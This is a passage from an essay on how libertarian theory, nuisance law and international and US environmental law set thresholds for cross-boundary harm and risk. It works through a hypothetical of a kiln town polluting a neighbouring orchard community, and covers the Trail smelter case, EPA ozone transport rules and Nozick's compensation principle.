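The leaves meet all these conditions. The kiln meets few of them, since two communities can bargain fairly easily, 40,000 crowns is a substantial sum, and the dust travels only one way. Epstein's account therefore explains why an enforcer could ignore the leaves and still hear the case about the kiln. However, it assumes that what people give up is worth little to them. A woman with bad asthma may lose far more from a leaf fire than she gains by being free to light one, and a community that burns nothing on principle gains nothing from that freedom. Under Epstein's argument, the saving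 to everybody else is a good enough reason to dismiss their claims.

The word "ordinary" causes more trouble. If Ridge were one of twenty tile-making towns in the district and Vale the only fruit-growing one, firing a kiln would be an ordinary use of land there, but it would still not be reciprocal. A threshold based on local custom gives the least protection to communities that live differently from their neighbours, and these communities most need a non-interference rule.

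Courts in nuisance cases also consider how the crossing would affect a person of normal sensibility. According to a summary of American noise law that Rothbard quotes, they consider the surroundings, the time of day and the defendant's conduct, and the noise must cause discomfort or injury to someone "of ordinary sensibilities". Without this condition, the most sensitive person in the district would set the limit. But suppose the smell of bread reaches Vale during the harvest fast. An ordinary person in Ridge would enjoy it, while an ordinary person in Vale who had eaten nothing since dawn might find it a torment and an insult. An enforcer over both communities has to decide which community's ordinary person to use as the standard.

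Some judges have gone further and asked how useful the nuisance is. Rothbard quotes a 1919 decision of the Supreme Court of Georgia, which held that nobody could sue over air pollution that was reasonably necessary to the enjoyment of life and "indispensable to the progress of society". Ridge would say that its kiln meets this test. Bramwell had rejected public benefit as an excuse for the brick-burner, and a community that does not consider more tiles to be progress has good reason to agree with him.

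### "Significant" harm between states

States need a threshold too, and the best-known ruling on pollution between them concerned a case much like Vale's. A company smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, and its fumes damaged land in the State of Washington (*Trail smelter case*, 1952, in UNRIAA, the United Nations' series of arbitral awards). Canada agreed in 1935 to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932. The two governments then asked a tribunal of one American, one Canadian and one Belgian to decide whether the smelter had done more damage since, and what it should have to do in future.

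In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Its second decision, in 1941, set a general rule that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory or the people and property there. The rule applies "when the case is of serious consequence" and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

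This rule sets one threshold for the size of the harm and another for the proof. The proof threshold is easier to meet than Rothbard's, since "clear and convincing" evidence can leave more doubt than a criminal court would accept. The harm threshold exempts injuries that are real but not serious. The tribunal's wording doesn't specify whether 40 tonnes of fruit is serious, so a tribunal applying it to Ridge and Vale would have to decide.

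The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, later drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm from activities that risk "significant" harm. Its commentary explains that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, so the Commission's threshold is lower than the tribunal's. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. Lawful activities in one state constantly affect other states, and the Commission regards these effects as tolerable below the threshold.

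Ridge's dust would probably qualify as significant, because it reduced Vale's harvest by nearly 4 per cent, a loss that can be measured by weighing the fruit. But the Commission also concedes that "significant" involves "a value determination", which depends on the circumstances of the case and on the period. It gives the example of a loss that seems insignificant when people do not yet understand or appreciate the resource but significant once they do, even though the physical damage is the same.

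Values can differ between places as well as periods. Suppose the dust also kills a moss on Vale's rocks. The moss has no market price or known medical use, but Vale's elders burn it at funerals. Botanists could measure the loss to the nearest gram, but an enforcer who thought of the moss as a weed would still find no significant harm. An enforcer who understood the funerals might decide the moss mattered more than the fruit.

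The articles avoid other disputes by covering only harm that comes from the physical consequences of an activity. This includes the dust but excludes harm from monetary or socio-economic policies. The Commission said it wanted to keep the subject manageable. It also gave the exposed state no veto, though that state can insist on taking part in managing the risk. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimize the risk of it. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on the articles.

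### Three ways to measure forty tonnes

The drafters might hope to replace "significant" with a number. Three ways of doing so give different results for the dust:

| Threshold | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Instruments find dust on the trees | The dust counts |
| Natural variation | Dust took 40 tonnes; weather alone moved the harvest by 50 | The rule ignores the dust |
| Cost | 40,000 crowns of fruit | Depends on whose costs the enforcer counts |

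A detection threshold is simple to check, but it restores most of the strict rule and becomes stricter whenever somebody invents a better instrument. Ridge could emit the same dust for fifty years and break the rule only in the last ten, even though the dust harmed the trees equally throughout.

The test of natural variation assumes that people have no complaint about a loss smaller than those they already accept from nature. Without any dust, this year's better weather would have raised the harvest from 1,000 tonnes to 1,050, so a loss of 40 falls within the usual range. But good and bad weather tend to cancel out over time, and dust only ever subtracts. Suppose that weather typically moves the harvest 50 tonnes above or below its average, independently each year. Over *n* years, its typical effect on the total is 50√n tonnes, while the dust takes 40n:

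- After one year, the dust has taken 40 tonnes, against 50 for the weather.
- After two years, it has taken 80, against about 71.
- After ten years, it has taken 400, against about 158.

The rule would therefore ignore the dust if the enforcer judged each year separately but count it if he judged two years together. The test also favours polluters whose neighbours have unreliable weather. At Northport, a town in the area damaged by the Trail smelter's fumes, yearly rainfall between 1923 and 1936 ranged from 9.60 to 26.04 inches. Harvests there must have varied considerably even without the fumes, but the tribunal still ordered compensation.

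A cost threshold requires more decisions, including how to divide the loss and whether to subtract it from any gains. Suppose the rule exempts any crossing that costs less than 100 crowns per person. Vale's lost fruit is worth 40,000 crowns. Divided among its 10,000 people, that is 4 crowns each, so the crossing is exempt. If twenty families own all the orchards, each family loses 2,000 crowns, and the rule applies. Ridge would rather subtract Vale's loss from the kiln's earnings of 60,000 crowns, which leaves a net gain and no cost.

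The enforcer could instead compare the damage with the cost of preventing it. A filter would save 35 of the 40 tonnes, worth 35,000 crowns a year. If the filter cost 20,000 a year, the damage would be worth preventing, but if it cost 50,000, Ridge could call the damage trivial by comparison. Under this test, a cheaper new filter could make the dust significant even though Vale's loss had not changed.

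### How small a risk may be

The discussion so far has concerned the size of harms that are certain to occur. Nozick also asked how low the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates a right. Lowering the permitted probability for graver harms would still run into his difficulty with the stolen penny.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) gives two reasons why it doesn't work well to ignore every risk below a chosen probability. For the first, suppose the limit is 1 in 500,000. A man takes 100,000 six-chambered revolvers with a single bullet among them, picks one at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000, so the rule ignores it. Yet most people would think that a bystander could use force to stop him. By contrast,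 nobody may use force to stop a neighbour from making toast, even though toasters sometimes start fires.

Smith's other case comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. Someone wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he pours it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A limit between those two figures forbids the pond and permits the river. But if the risks are independent, the probability that the river harms at least one person is

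1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

A polluter could thus get under the limit by endangering more people.

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the fact that we need people's consent to impose some risks on them but not others. As Smith describes McCarthy's view, imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement. This view correctly implies that the river case is worse than the pond case, because the river case involves a million infringements instead of one. Smith objects that it also makes a right so weak that wanting a slice of toast can outweigh it. McCarthy distinguishes toast from roulette by intention, since the roulette player means to impose a risk and the cook does not. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays the roulette game only because a third party has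 offered him toast to do it. This man has no wish to endanger anybody, but his conduct is hardly any better than the other roulette player's.

Smith suggests measuring risk instead by how much special explanation a harm would need if it happened. On this account, which he calls normic, the less explanation the harm would need, the higher the risk. If the gun killed the stranger, the death would need no special explanation, since the bullet had to be somewhere. If the toaster killed a neighbour, people would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a sleeping cook. So the roulette player imposes a high risk however many revolvers there are, and the cook imposes a low one. In the river case, if it would be normal for the chemical to harm somebody downstream, it must also be normal for it to harm at least one particular person, so spreading a high risk over a crowd cannot make everyone's individual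 risk low.

This is an ingenious account of the roulette case, but an enforcer would have trouble using it alone. Suppose Ridge stores explosives at the border, and one such store in fifty blows up each year. Any explosion would have its own special explanation, such as a dropped lamp or a drunken guard, so the store might count as a low risk. Smith mentions that people could have a right against high risks of both kinds, which would cover the store but still require a probability limit. The account may also forbid too much, perhaps even the faint radiation that human bodies give off. If chance alone determines which particle of radiation damages a cell, a cancer from very faint radiation might need no more explanation than the bullet.

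### One in a million

Gerald Sauer (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, was willing to name figures. He wanted limits that respected both people's safety and their freedom to act, and that did not depend on anyone's particular values, age or health. For serious injury or death, he proposed the following:

- A court may stop an activity that imposes a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000 or more.
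- It should offer no remedy if the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million or less.
- Around one in a million, it should look for a compromise.

He began with lifetime risk. He considered a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury from other people's activities clearly too high and a 1 in 100,000 chance clearly trivial, which leaves a grey area around 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over eighty years, which falls in that area.

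The figures give sensible results in his examples. A developer may not put up a tall building without earthquake protection if its yearly chance of falling on the house next door is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A homeowner has no valid complaint about a barbecue with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of burning him. In another example, a company's explosives shed poses a risk of about 1 in a million to a nearby businessman, and a concrete box costing a few hundred dollars would make it much safer. The company should buy the box, and the businessman should pay part of the price.

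Sauer was stricter about substances that enter someone's surroundings. They should meet the first standard and also add no more than about a hundredth of the natural toxic risk. In his example, a nuclear plant exposes a neighbour to 10 units of radiation a year, when nature already supplies 100. This raises the neighbour's yearly chance of cancer by about one in a million. The same risk from an explosion would call for a compromise, but because this one comes from radiation, the plant has to reduce the exposure to 1 unit. Sauer justified the difference by people's right not to be disturbed in their own space, so his figures depend partly on how a risk reaches people, as well as on how large it is. If the drafters used the same fraction for harvests, they would ignore only losses below half a tonne, a hundredth of the 50 tonnes caused by weather, and the loss from the dust would be eighty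 times the limit. Comparing a cross-boundary effect with nature is therefore of little use until someone chooses the fraction.

James Johnston, an oil company economist who commented on Sauer's proposal, objected that it left out the size of the damage. He thought people would go to court when probability multiplied by damage was well above the ordinary riskiness of life. The International Law Commission's articles similarly combine the two, covering both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. Johnston also doubted that anyone could know risks and damage well enough for such a system to work. Sauer had tried to allow for this by requiring estimates only to the nearest power of ten, which experts might agree on even if they disagreed about details.

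The number of people exposed matters as well. Suppose that an activity gives everyone nearby a one-in-a-million chance of death each year:

Among 10,000 people: 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

Among 10 million people: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

This would mean about one death in a century in Vale and about ten every year in a large city. A limit on the risk to each person treats the two activities alike. Its defenders can say, with Nozick, that people are separate, and that nobody in the city bears ten deaths or faces a greater danger than anyone in Vale. A critic will answer that the enforcer knows about ten people in the city will die each year.

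The drafters could limit expected deaths instead, say to 0.1 a year for each activity. The yearly risk to each person could then be at most 1 in 100 million beside the city but 1 in 100,000 beside Vale, a thousand times as high, because fewer people live in Vale. Measuring the danger cannot settle whether the rule should protect each person equally or prevent as many deaths as possible, because that depends on whose interests matter and how much.

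### When the exact number matters

Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. If the limit is a risk of one in a million, a kiln just below it may run and an almost identical kiln just above it may not. This is not a serious objection in itself. Societies set voting ages and speed limits although nothing important changes on an eighteenth birthday or at one extra mile an hour. People accept these limits because they would rather have a clear line than argue over every case.

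If Ridge and Vale both thought that the limit should lie between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 2 million, they could take the midpoint or toss a coin. For Vale's 10,000 people, those limits correspond to about one death in fifty years and one in two hundred. Both communities might well decide that settling quickly mattered more than getting the limit they preferred. They could then set the number by a procedure they both accept, without anyone having to show that it was the right number.

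The same range of risk leaves more deaths in dispute when the population is larger. For 10 million people, it runs from 20 deaths a year down to 5. Sauer's range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, runs from 100 deaths a year down to 1. Rough figures make it easier for experts to agree about a risk, but in a city of that size, the risk that a court may stop and the risk that it must ignore differ by 99 deaths a year.

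The communities also have to find a range of limits that both accept. This is fairly easy for dangers that each imposes on the other, such as carts on the border road, because both gain freedom from a looser limit and safety from a tighter one. It is harder for the kiln, which endangers only Vale. Ridge always gains from a looser limit and Vale from a tighter one, so Ridge might accept nothing stricter than 1 in 100,000 and Vale nothing looser than 1 in 10 million. Neither would then have a reason to accept a coin toss between those two limits.

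## Dealing with effects that add up across many sources

A limit that Ridge and Vale both accept can still fail when other communities build kilns. Suppose the rule ignores any kiln that costs Vale less than 1 per cent of the 1,050 tonnes it would pick in clean air, or 10.5 tonnes. The rule covers Ridge's kiln, which costs Vale 40 tonnes, so Ridge closes it. Then fifty communities upwind each build a small kiln that costs Vale 8 tonnes. Every kiln is within the limit, but the total loss is

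50 × 8 = 400 tonnes, and 400 / 1,050 ≈ 38 per cent.

Vale picks 650 tonnes and has no claim against anybody. Ridge could have got round the rule on its own by replacing its old kiln with five small ones that together destroyed the same 40 tonnes a year.

Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. To keep the total loss to 40 tonnes, the drafters would have to allow each kiln only 0.8 tonnes, or 0.08 if there were five hundred kilns. A limit that low would close a small, isolated kiln whose effects Vale would hardly notice. The right limit for one kiln therefore depends on how many others there are.

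It may also be impossible to say how much damage each kiln does. Suppose the trees can tolerate the dust of twenty-five kilns without losing any fruit, and each further kiln destroys 16 tonnes of fruit. Fifty kilns still destroy 400 tonnes. But any one of them would do no damage alone, and closing any one of them now would save 16 tonnes. Those fifty savings add up to 800 tonnes, twice the fruit that Vale lost. The enforcer could assign each kiln 8 tonnes because the kilns are identical, but it would be choosing that figure by convention rather than measuring it.

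### Acts that make no noticeable difference

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, wired to a machine, and each turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns all thousand switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" still act very wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

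Shelly Kagan denied that such acts make no difference. If someone asked a victim after every press how much it hurt, the answer would have to change at some point, so each press has a chance of being the one that changes it. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such press, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If Kagan is right, an enforcer can treat each contribution as a small risk of a larger harm. If Parfit is right, the enforcer has to decide which acts belong to the set, for example whether to include Vale's own bonfires with the kilns.

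Libertarians may have a way to condemn tiny contributions without settling this dispute. Torpman (2021), in *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, applies the idea behind the strict rule to greenhouse gases. These gases physically reach other people and their property, so one person's emissions cross boundaries even if they harm nobody.

Torpman considers and rejects narrower definitions of a crossing. If only perceptible effects counted, molesting a sleeping person without waking her would not cross her boundary. If only effects that reduce someone's options counted, a man could borrow your car without asking, as long as he returned it before you needed it.

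Torpman next assumes that a person who freely does something implicitly consents to others doing the same. Everyone has to breathe and eat, so everyone consents to the emissions this requires. But a poor farmer who emits very little has not consented to a rich man's flights. Torpman concludes that emissions beyond basic needs violate rights unless the emitter offsets them.

Some philosophers think that individual emissions do cause harm. Torpman quotes John Broome's estimate that one year's emissions by a person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by a few days in total. If three days are spread over eight billion people, each loses about 30 millionths of a second. A libertarian who thinks of people as separate could object that nobody loses three days. Torpman answers that tiny harms are still harms, but the argument about crossings does not depend on them.

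Under that argument, Vale has a complaint against each of the fifty kilns, but it would have the same complaint against a lone kiln, so the argument doesn't explain why the fifty together are so much worse. It also comes close to the strict rule again, because the fifty communities have arguably consented to each other's dust, while Vale has no kiln and has consented to none of it. The exception for basic needs also requires somebody to decide what people need, and a town whose only trade is tiles might say that it needs its kiln to feed its children.

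### Ozone from other states

American regulators have a working procedure for a problem much like Vale's. Ground-level ozone, a main ingredient of smog, forms from gases that power plants, factories and vehicles emit, and the wind carries it across state lines. Farber observes in *Unpacking EME Homer* that pollution from elsewhere can prevent even the most diligent state from meeting federal air standards. The "good neighbor" provision of the Clean Air Act therefore requires every state to prohibit emissions that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet a standard or interfere with its continued compliance.

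The current ozone standard, set in 2015, is 70 parts per billion (ppb). EPA's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026), a proposal by the federal Environmental Protection Agency, describes four steps for applying the provision:

1. Find the monitoring sites that will probably exceed the standard, or that would exceed it if the weather favoured ozone.
2. Use a computer model to estimate how much each upwind state adds to the ozone at each site on the worst days. EPA has usually treated a state as "linked" to a site if it adds at least 1 per cent of the standard, or 0.70 ppb, and has ignored smaller amounts as de minimis.
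3. Decide which of a linked state's emissions are "significant", taking account of air quality and the cost of reducing them.
4. Adopt permanent, enforceable limits that achieve the reductions.

This 1 per cent test works better than the one that all fifty kilns passed, because EPA adds up all the sources in a state before applying it. If the fifty kilns were in five states, with ten in each, Vale would lose 80 tonnes to each state, far over the limit of 10.5. However, the test protects Vale only if state borders happen to group the kilns together. If each kiln were in a separate state, all fifty would pass again.

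A linked state does not automatically have to cut its emissions. The test only determines which states' emissions EPA will examine further, so EPA can set a low limit.

EPA also considers how much of the combined pollution a threshold would capture. In 2018 it compared several thresholds and found that, nationally, 0.70 ppb captured 77 per cent of the ozone from upwind states and 1 ppb captured 70 per cent. It warned that 2 ppb would capture notably less at most sites and might not be enough to address the states' collective contribution. Starting from the total is a sensible improvement on asking whether each contribution looks small. For the fifty identical kilns, a limit would capture all of the damage if set below 8 tonnes and none if set above.

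Choosing between the thresholds requires a judgement, which the percentages cannot replace, about whether catching another 7 per cent of the pollution justifies examining more states. A state that adds 0.8 ppb, for example, would be examined under one threshold but not the other.

### Sharing the cuts by cost

In 2011, the EPA required 28 eastern states to reduce power-plant emissions that drifted across their borders. It calculated how much each state could cut at a given cost per ton and applied the same cost limits to all of them. A state with many cheap reductions available therefore had to cut more than one whose plants already had good filters, even if both sent the same amount of pollution downwind.

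A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2012. According to The Daily Signal, the court objected that a state might have to cut more than its own significant contribution to another state's problem. The obvious alternative was to divide the cuts in proportion to each state's contribution.

An invented example shows why it is difficult to divide reductions in proportion to each state's contribution. Towns A and B are both 2 ppb over the ozone standard. States X and Y each add 4 ppb to the ozone in A, so proportional shares would require each to reduce its contribution there by 1 ppb. Only Y affects B, where it also adds 4 ppb, so Y has to halve its emissions to bring B within the standard. That also removes 2 ppb from A, which brings A within the standard without any cut by X. If X makes its proportional cut anyway, A's air ends up cleaner than the law requires. If X does nothing, Y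 makes the entire reduction in A, although the two states contributed equally. Such conflicts are widespread when there are dozens of states and monitoring sites.

The Supreme Court voted six to two to restore EPA's rule in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014). Writing for the majority, Justice Ginsburg pointed out that most upwind states pollute several downwind states in varying amounts. As JD Supra's *The Wind Bloweth Where It Listeth* explains, one state may be more responsible than another at one site and less so at the next. According to MPR News' *Court revives EPA rule on cross-state pollution* (2014), the Court agreed with EPA that exact proportional cuts were impossible in practice.

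Opponents of the rule argued that the cost of a reduction has nothing to do with the amount a state contributes. Courthouse News quotes Ginsburg's reply that EPA had to choose which of several equal amounts to eliminate and sensibly chose the cheaper ones, which she called "an efficient and equitable solution". Justia's *Envtl. Prot. Agency v. EME Homer City Generation, L. P* (2014) summarizes the argument that this is fair because equal cost limits are stricter on states that have done less to control pollution in the past. The Court also ruled that EPA may not make a state cut more than is needed to bring every downwind state within the standard, or reduce the state's contribution below the 1 per cent threshold.

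The opponents had a point about the wording. Legal Planet's *More About EPA's Victory* (2014) admits that "contribute significantly" sounds like a physical question about how much pollution travels from one state to another. But no state causes the violation alone, and whether one state contributes to it depends on how much the others emit. Similarly, if the trees can tolerate twenty-five kilns, whether one kiln contributes to the harm depends on how many others there are.

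The Court held that Congress had left open how to share the cuts and that EPA's choice to use cost was reasonable. It did not decide that cost was the only fair basis. The ruling relied on a doctrine of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which the Court abandoned in 2024. The fifty kiln-owning communities and Vale also lack what the states had, a common legislature that had given the job to an agency.

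### The rule in 2026

EPA's most recent plan for sharing the cuts, the 2023 Good Neighbor Plan, limited emissions from power plants and, for the first time, other industrial sources in 23 states. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2024 in *Ohio v. EPA*. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules*, the majority thought EPA had not explained whether its cost calculations would change if some states dropped out. The same question applies to any shared limit. If twenty of the fifty kiln owners leave the scheme, the drafters have to decide whether the other thirty must cut more or Vale must accept more dust.

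In January 2026, EPA proposed approving eight states' plans without requiring further cuts, and raising the usual threshold for the 2015 standard from 0.70 ppb to 1 ppb. It gave legal as well as scientific reasons. Its 2018 guidance had suggested that 1 ppb might be acceptable, some states had relied on that guidance, and two appeals courts had ruled against EPA for rejecting plans that did so. EPA also invited comments on thresholds as high as 2 ppb or 5 per cent of the standard (3.5 ppb). Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Air Quality State Implementation Plans; Approvals and Promulgations* (2026) objected that the proposal relied on outdated modelling and would increase health risks downwind.

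In March, the Fifth Circuit appeals court (2026) cancelled EPA's earlier rejection of Texas's plan because of the new proposal. The Harvard programme's timeline, which runs to July 2026, lists no final version of the proposal and no end to the suspension of the 2023 plan. EPA said in its *Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport* (2026) that it intended to deal with the remaining states in a separate action during 2026. Older rules still enforce the states' duties under the weaker 2008 standard, according to EPA's *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*.

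### What the World Court said about climate change

Countries have no equivalent of the EPA to share out cuts in greenhouse gases. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, unanimously issued *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an opinion on what countries still owe one another. The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states as a judgment would, but it carries great legal weight.

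The Court held that the ordinary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm applies to the climate, rejecting the argument of many large emitters that this duty does not suit a problem with so many causes. It also held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and private parties, even when it is difficult to identify any one state's share. A state therefore can't excuse itself by showing that its own emissions would have been harmless alone.

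The Court said that states have a duty of diligence. They must do what they reasonably can to prevent the harm, including regulating private companies, but the Court did not treat every emission as a wrong. It called the standard stringent and said that it varies with a state's capabilities and circumstances, among other things, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one. A state may breach the duty by failing to act, for instance by continuing to subsidize fossil fuels.

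The Court said that scientists can work out each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. An injured state may hold any one state responsible for breaching its duty without having to sue all the others. But to get compensation, it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its own damage, which the Court left for judges to assess case by case.

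This approach would deal with some of the fifty kilns. If a town could easily afford a filter and refused to fit one, it would breach its duty even though Vale lost only 8 tonnes to its kiln. But requiring diligence does not cap the total loss. If all fifty towns did their reasonable best and each still destroyed 6 tonnes, Vale would lose 300 tonnes and no town would have breached its duty. The enforcer would also have to decide how much effort is reasonable for a poor town. The Court did not calculate a fair share of emissions for each country, and it took the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C from what states had already agreed.

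### Dividing a cap among fifty kilns

The alternative is to start with a cap on the total damage and divide it among the sources. Suppose each of the fifty kilns destroys 8 tonnes of Vale's fruit, as in the original example, and the enforcer caps the total loss at 200 tonnes, so the kilns have to halve their combined damage. Ten of the kiln-owning towns have burned lime or tiles for a century, and the other forty started recently. Ten towns, not necessarily the same ones, are very poor. Half the kilns can remove all their dust at a cost of 500 crowns for each tonne of fruit saved, and the other half at 2,000 crowns.

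| Basis of division | Fruit each kiln may destroy |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 tonnes each |
| Past use as a right | 8 tonnes for each of the ten oldest, 3 for the others |
| Past use as a debt | None for the ten oldest, 5 tonnes for the others |
| Cost | None for the 25 that are cheap to clean, 8 tonnes for the others |
| Need | 8 tonnes for each of the ten poorest, 3 for the others |

Every row totals 200 tonnes. If dust from all the kilns affects the trees equally, Vale has no reason to prefer one row to another, but the choice matters a great deal to the kiln owners.

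Equal shares require a choice of unit, so they are less neutral than they look. A town of ten thousand people and a village of five hundred each get 4 tonnes if shares are equal per kiln, but the town gets twenty times as much as the village if shares are equal per person. Equal shares per kiln also reward anyone who splits one kiln into two.

Knowing who polluted first does not settle who may continue, because past use supports opposite answers. An old tile-making town can argue that it built its life around the kiln before the others arrived, the kind of claim Rothbard wanted courts to protect. A new town can reply that the old one has released dust for a century without charge and should now give others a turn. Developing countries make a similar argument about carbon emissions.

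Dividing by cost saves the most money. Under equal shares, all fifty kilns cut 4 tonnes, which costs

25 × 4 × 500 + 25 × 4 × 2,000 = 250,000 crowns.

If only the cheap kilns cut their emissions, the same 200-tonne reduction costs 200 × 500 = 100,000 crowns. The owners of those kilns pay 4,000 crowns per kiln, and the other owners pay nothing. That seems fair if a kiln is cheap to clean because its owner never installed a filter, which was part of the defence of EPA's method, but less fair if it is cheap to clean because it is on a convenient site.

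Dividing by need protects the towns that would suffer most from a cut, but somebody has to decide what counts as need. A poor town may need income, and another may need tiles for a temple that its neighbours consider a luxury. The fifty towns could avoid these arguments by holding a vote or a lottery, if they all accepted the result.

Refusing to divide anything is not neutral either. *Property in Land and Other Resources* (Cole and Ostrom, 2012) includes a chapter by Cole on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), a case from Virginia, where red cedars carried a fungus that did them no harm but damaged nearby apple trees. The state ordered owners to destroy infected cedars, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. Cole points out that if Virginia had done nothing, it would in effect have given the cedar growers the right to ruin the apples. Likewise, an enforcer who sets no cap gives the kiln owners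 the right to destroy all 400 tonnes.

The size of the cap directly affects Vale, so the kiln owners cannot settle it among themselves. An economist might suggest saving fruit until the next tonne costs more to save than it is worth. At the market price of 1,000 crowns a tonne, this means cleaning only the kilns that are cheap to clean, so Vale loses 200 tonnes. But this values an orchard only by the market price of its fruit. If Vale's people valued their harvest at 3,000 crowns a tonne because they had tended the trees for generations, the same calculation would require cleaning all fifty kilns. At 400 crowns a tonne, it would require cleaning none, even though the uncleaned kilns destroy 400 tonnes whichever value the enforcer uses.

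## Allowing crossings by payment, bargain or agreed judge

An enforcer who caps the dust from fifty kilns has to put a value on Vale's fruit. Some drafters would rather let the parties decide that value. Ridge could pay for each crossing, the two communities could bargain, or they could go to a judge both accept. For simplicity, suppose again that Ridge has the only kiln, which earns 60,000 crowns a year and destroys fruit worth 40,000.

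### Four rules for one kiln

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, set out the main ways of arranging payment. They pointed out that the state must first decide who holds an entitlement, such as the right to make dust or the right to forbid it. Otherwise, the stronger or shrewder party wins. The state must then decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that a public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more.

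With two possible holders and two kinds of protection, there are four rules for the kiln:

1. Vale may forbid the kiln, and Ridge has to buy permission at Vale's price.
2. Ridge may fire the kiln if it pays Vale damages, which the enforcer sets.
3. Ridge may fire the kiln, and Vale has to buy its closure at Ridge's price.
4. Vale may close the kiln if it pays Ridge compensation, which the enforcer sets.

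Legal writers had overlooked the fourth rule. Calabresi and Melamed recommended it for cases like that of a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and dirties the air of a rich district. Under this rule, the district's homeowners could make the factory switch to better coal, but they would have to pay for the change.

A property rule seems to suit non-interference best, because once the right is assigned, only the parties decide what it is worth. But it works badly when there are many owners. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park, a total of $10 million. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, a total of $8 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but some owners may hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and some townspeople may pretend not to want a park, hoping others will pay for it.

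A public body could get the park built by setting the prices itself, but it might set them wrongly. One owner may want $12,000 for a plot just like those his neighbours sold for $10,000, and nobody else can tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place. Governments that take land pay what it is worth "objectively" and accept that this will sometimes be too little. An enforcer who did the same would pay Vale's growers for their fruit but not for their attachment to trees their grandparents planted.

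Calabresi and Melamed also explain that the law penalizes a robber beyond the value of what he took because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule at will. This extra penalty, which they call an "undefinable kicker", is meant to make people get the owner's consent before taking something.

### Crossing with compensation

Nozick's permission to cross a boundary and compensate works like a liability rule, except that the victim's own preferences set the price. The payment must leave her no worse off, in her own view, than she would have been without the crossing and the payment. Ridge could therefore fire its kiln, pay Vale 40,000 crowns and keep 20,000. Polluters could pay small sums into a common fund without first asking everyone downwind. The principle also explains why you may push a stranger out of the way of a bus without owing her compensation, since she will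 be glad you did.

If the principle applied everywhere, however, a stranger could break your arm as long as he paid you enough afterwards. Nozick tried to limit the principle, but Sobel argues that Nozick's reasons for limiting it don't work.

One of Nozick's reasons was that bare compensation is unfair, because the person who crosses keeps all the gain. Sobel replies that this person can pay more, which is true, but someone has to decide how much more. An equal split of the 20,000-crown gain would give Vale 50,000 crowns in total. Vale might ask for more because it is poor, and Ridge might offer less because it built the kiln.

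Nozick also worried that if strangers may break arms for a fee, even people whose arms nobody breaks will be afraid, and it is unclear who should compensate them. Sobel answers that, for a libertarian, fear cannot turn a permissible act into a violation. People may also fear falling down a well and dying because nobody helps them, and libertarians don't conclude that they have a right to rescue. This is a good reply to Nozick, but drafters who don't share his view of rescue could still count the fear.

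Finally, Nozick thought that such a system uses people as means and lets others thwart their plans. Sobel points out that the use of people Nozick condemned was sacrificing one person for others, and that a victim who is no worse off has not been sacrificed.

If these limits fail, boundaries mark a level of welfare below which other people may not push you, rather than what they may not do. Vale's boundary would let the dust in but guarantee that Vale was as content as it would have been in clean air. Sobel notes that this conflicts with Nozick's own idea of property as the right to decide what happens to a thing, since other people could now decide for a fee. This result is also awkward when an owner who expressly forbade a crossing at any price then finds that the money did make up for it.

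Sobel doubts that the principle solves the problem of pollution. He imagines someone like the late Howard Hughes, who is very rich and hates the slightest impurity in his air. Because compensation would mean little to him, he could stop everyone else from driving. An objective measure of welfare would avoid this problem, but only by overruling his view of his own life. Deaths raise another problem. A billion people might each accept a small sum for a one-in-a-billion risk of death, but if compensation is due for the damage itself rather than the risk, no sum will satisfy the one who dies.

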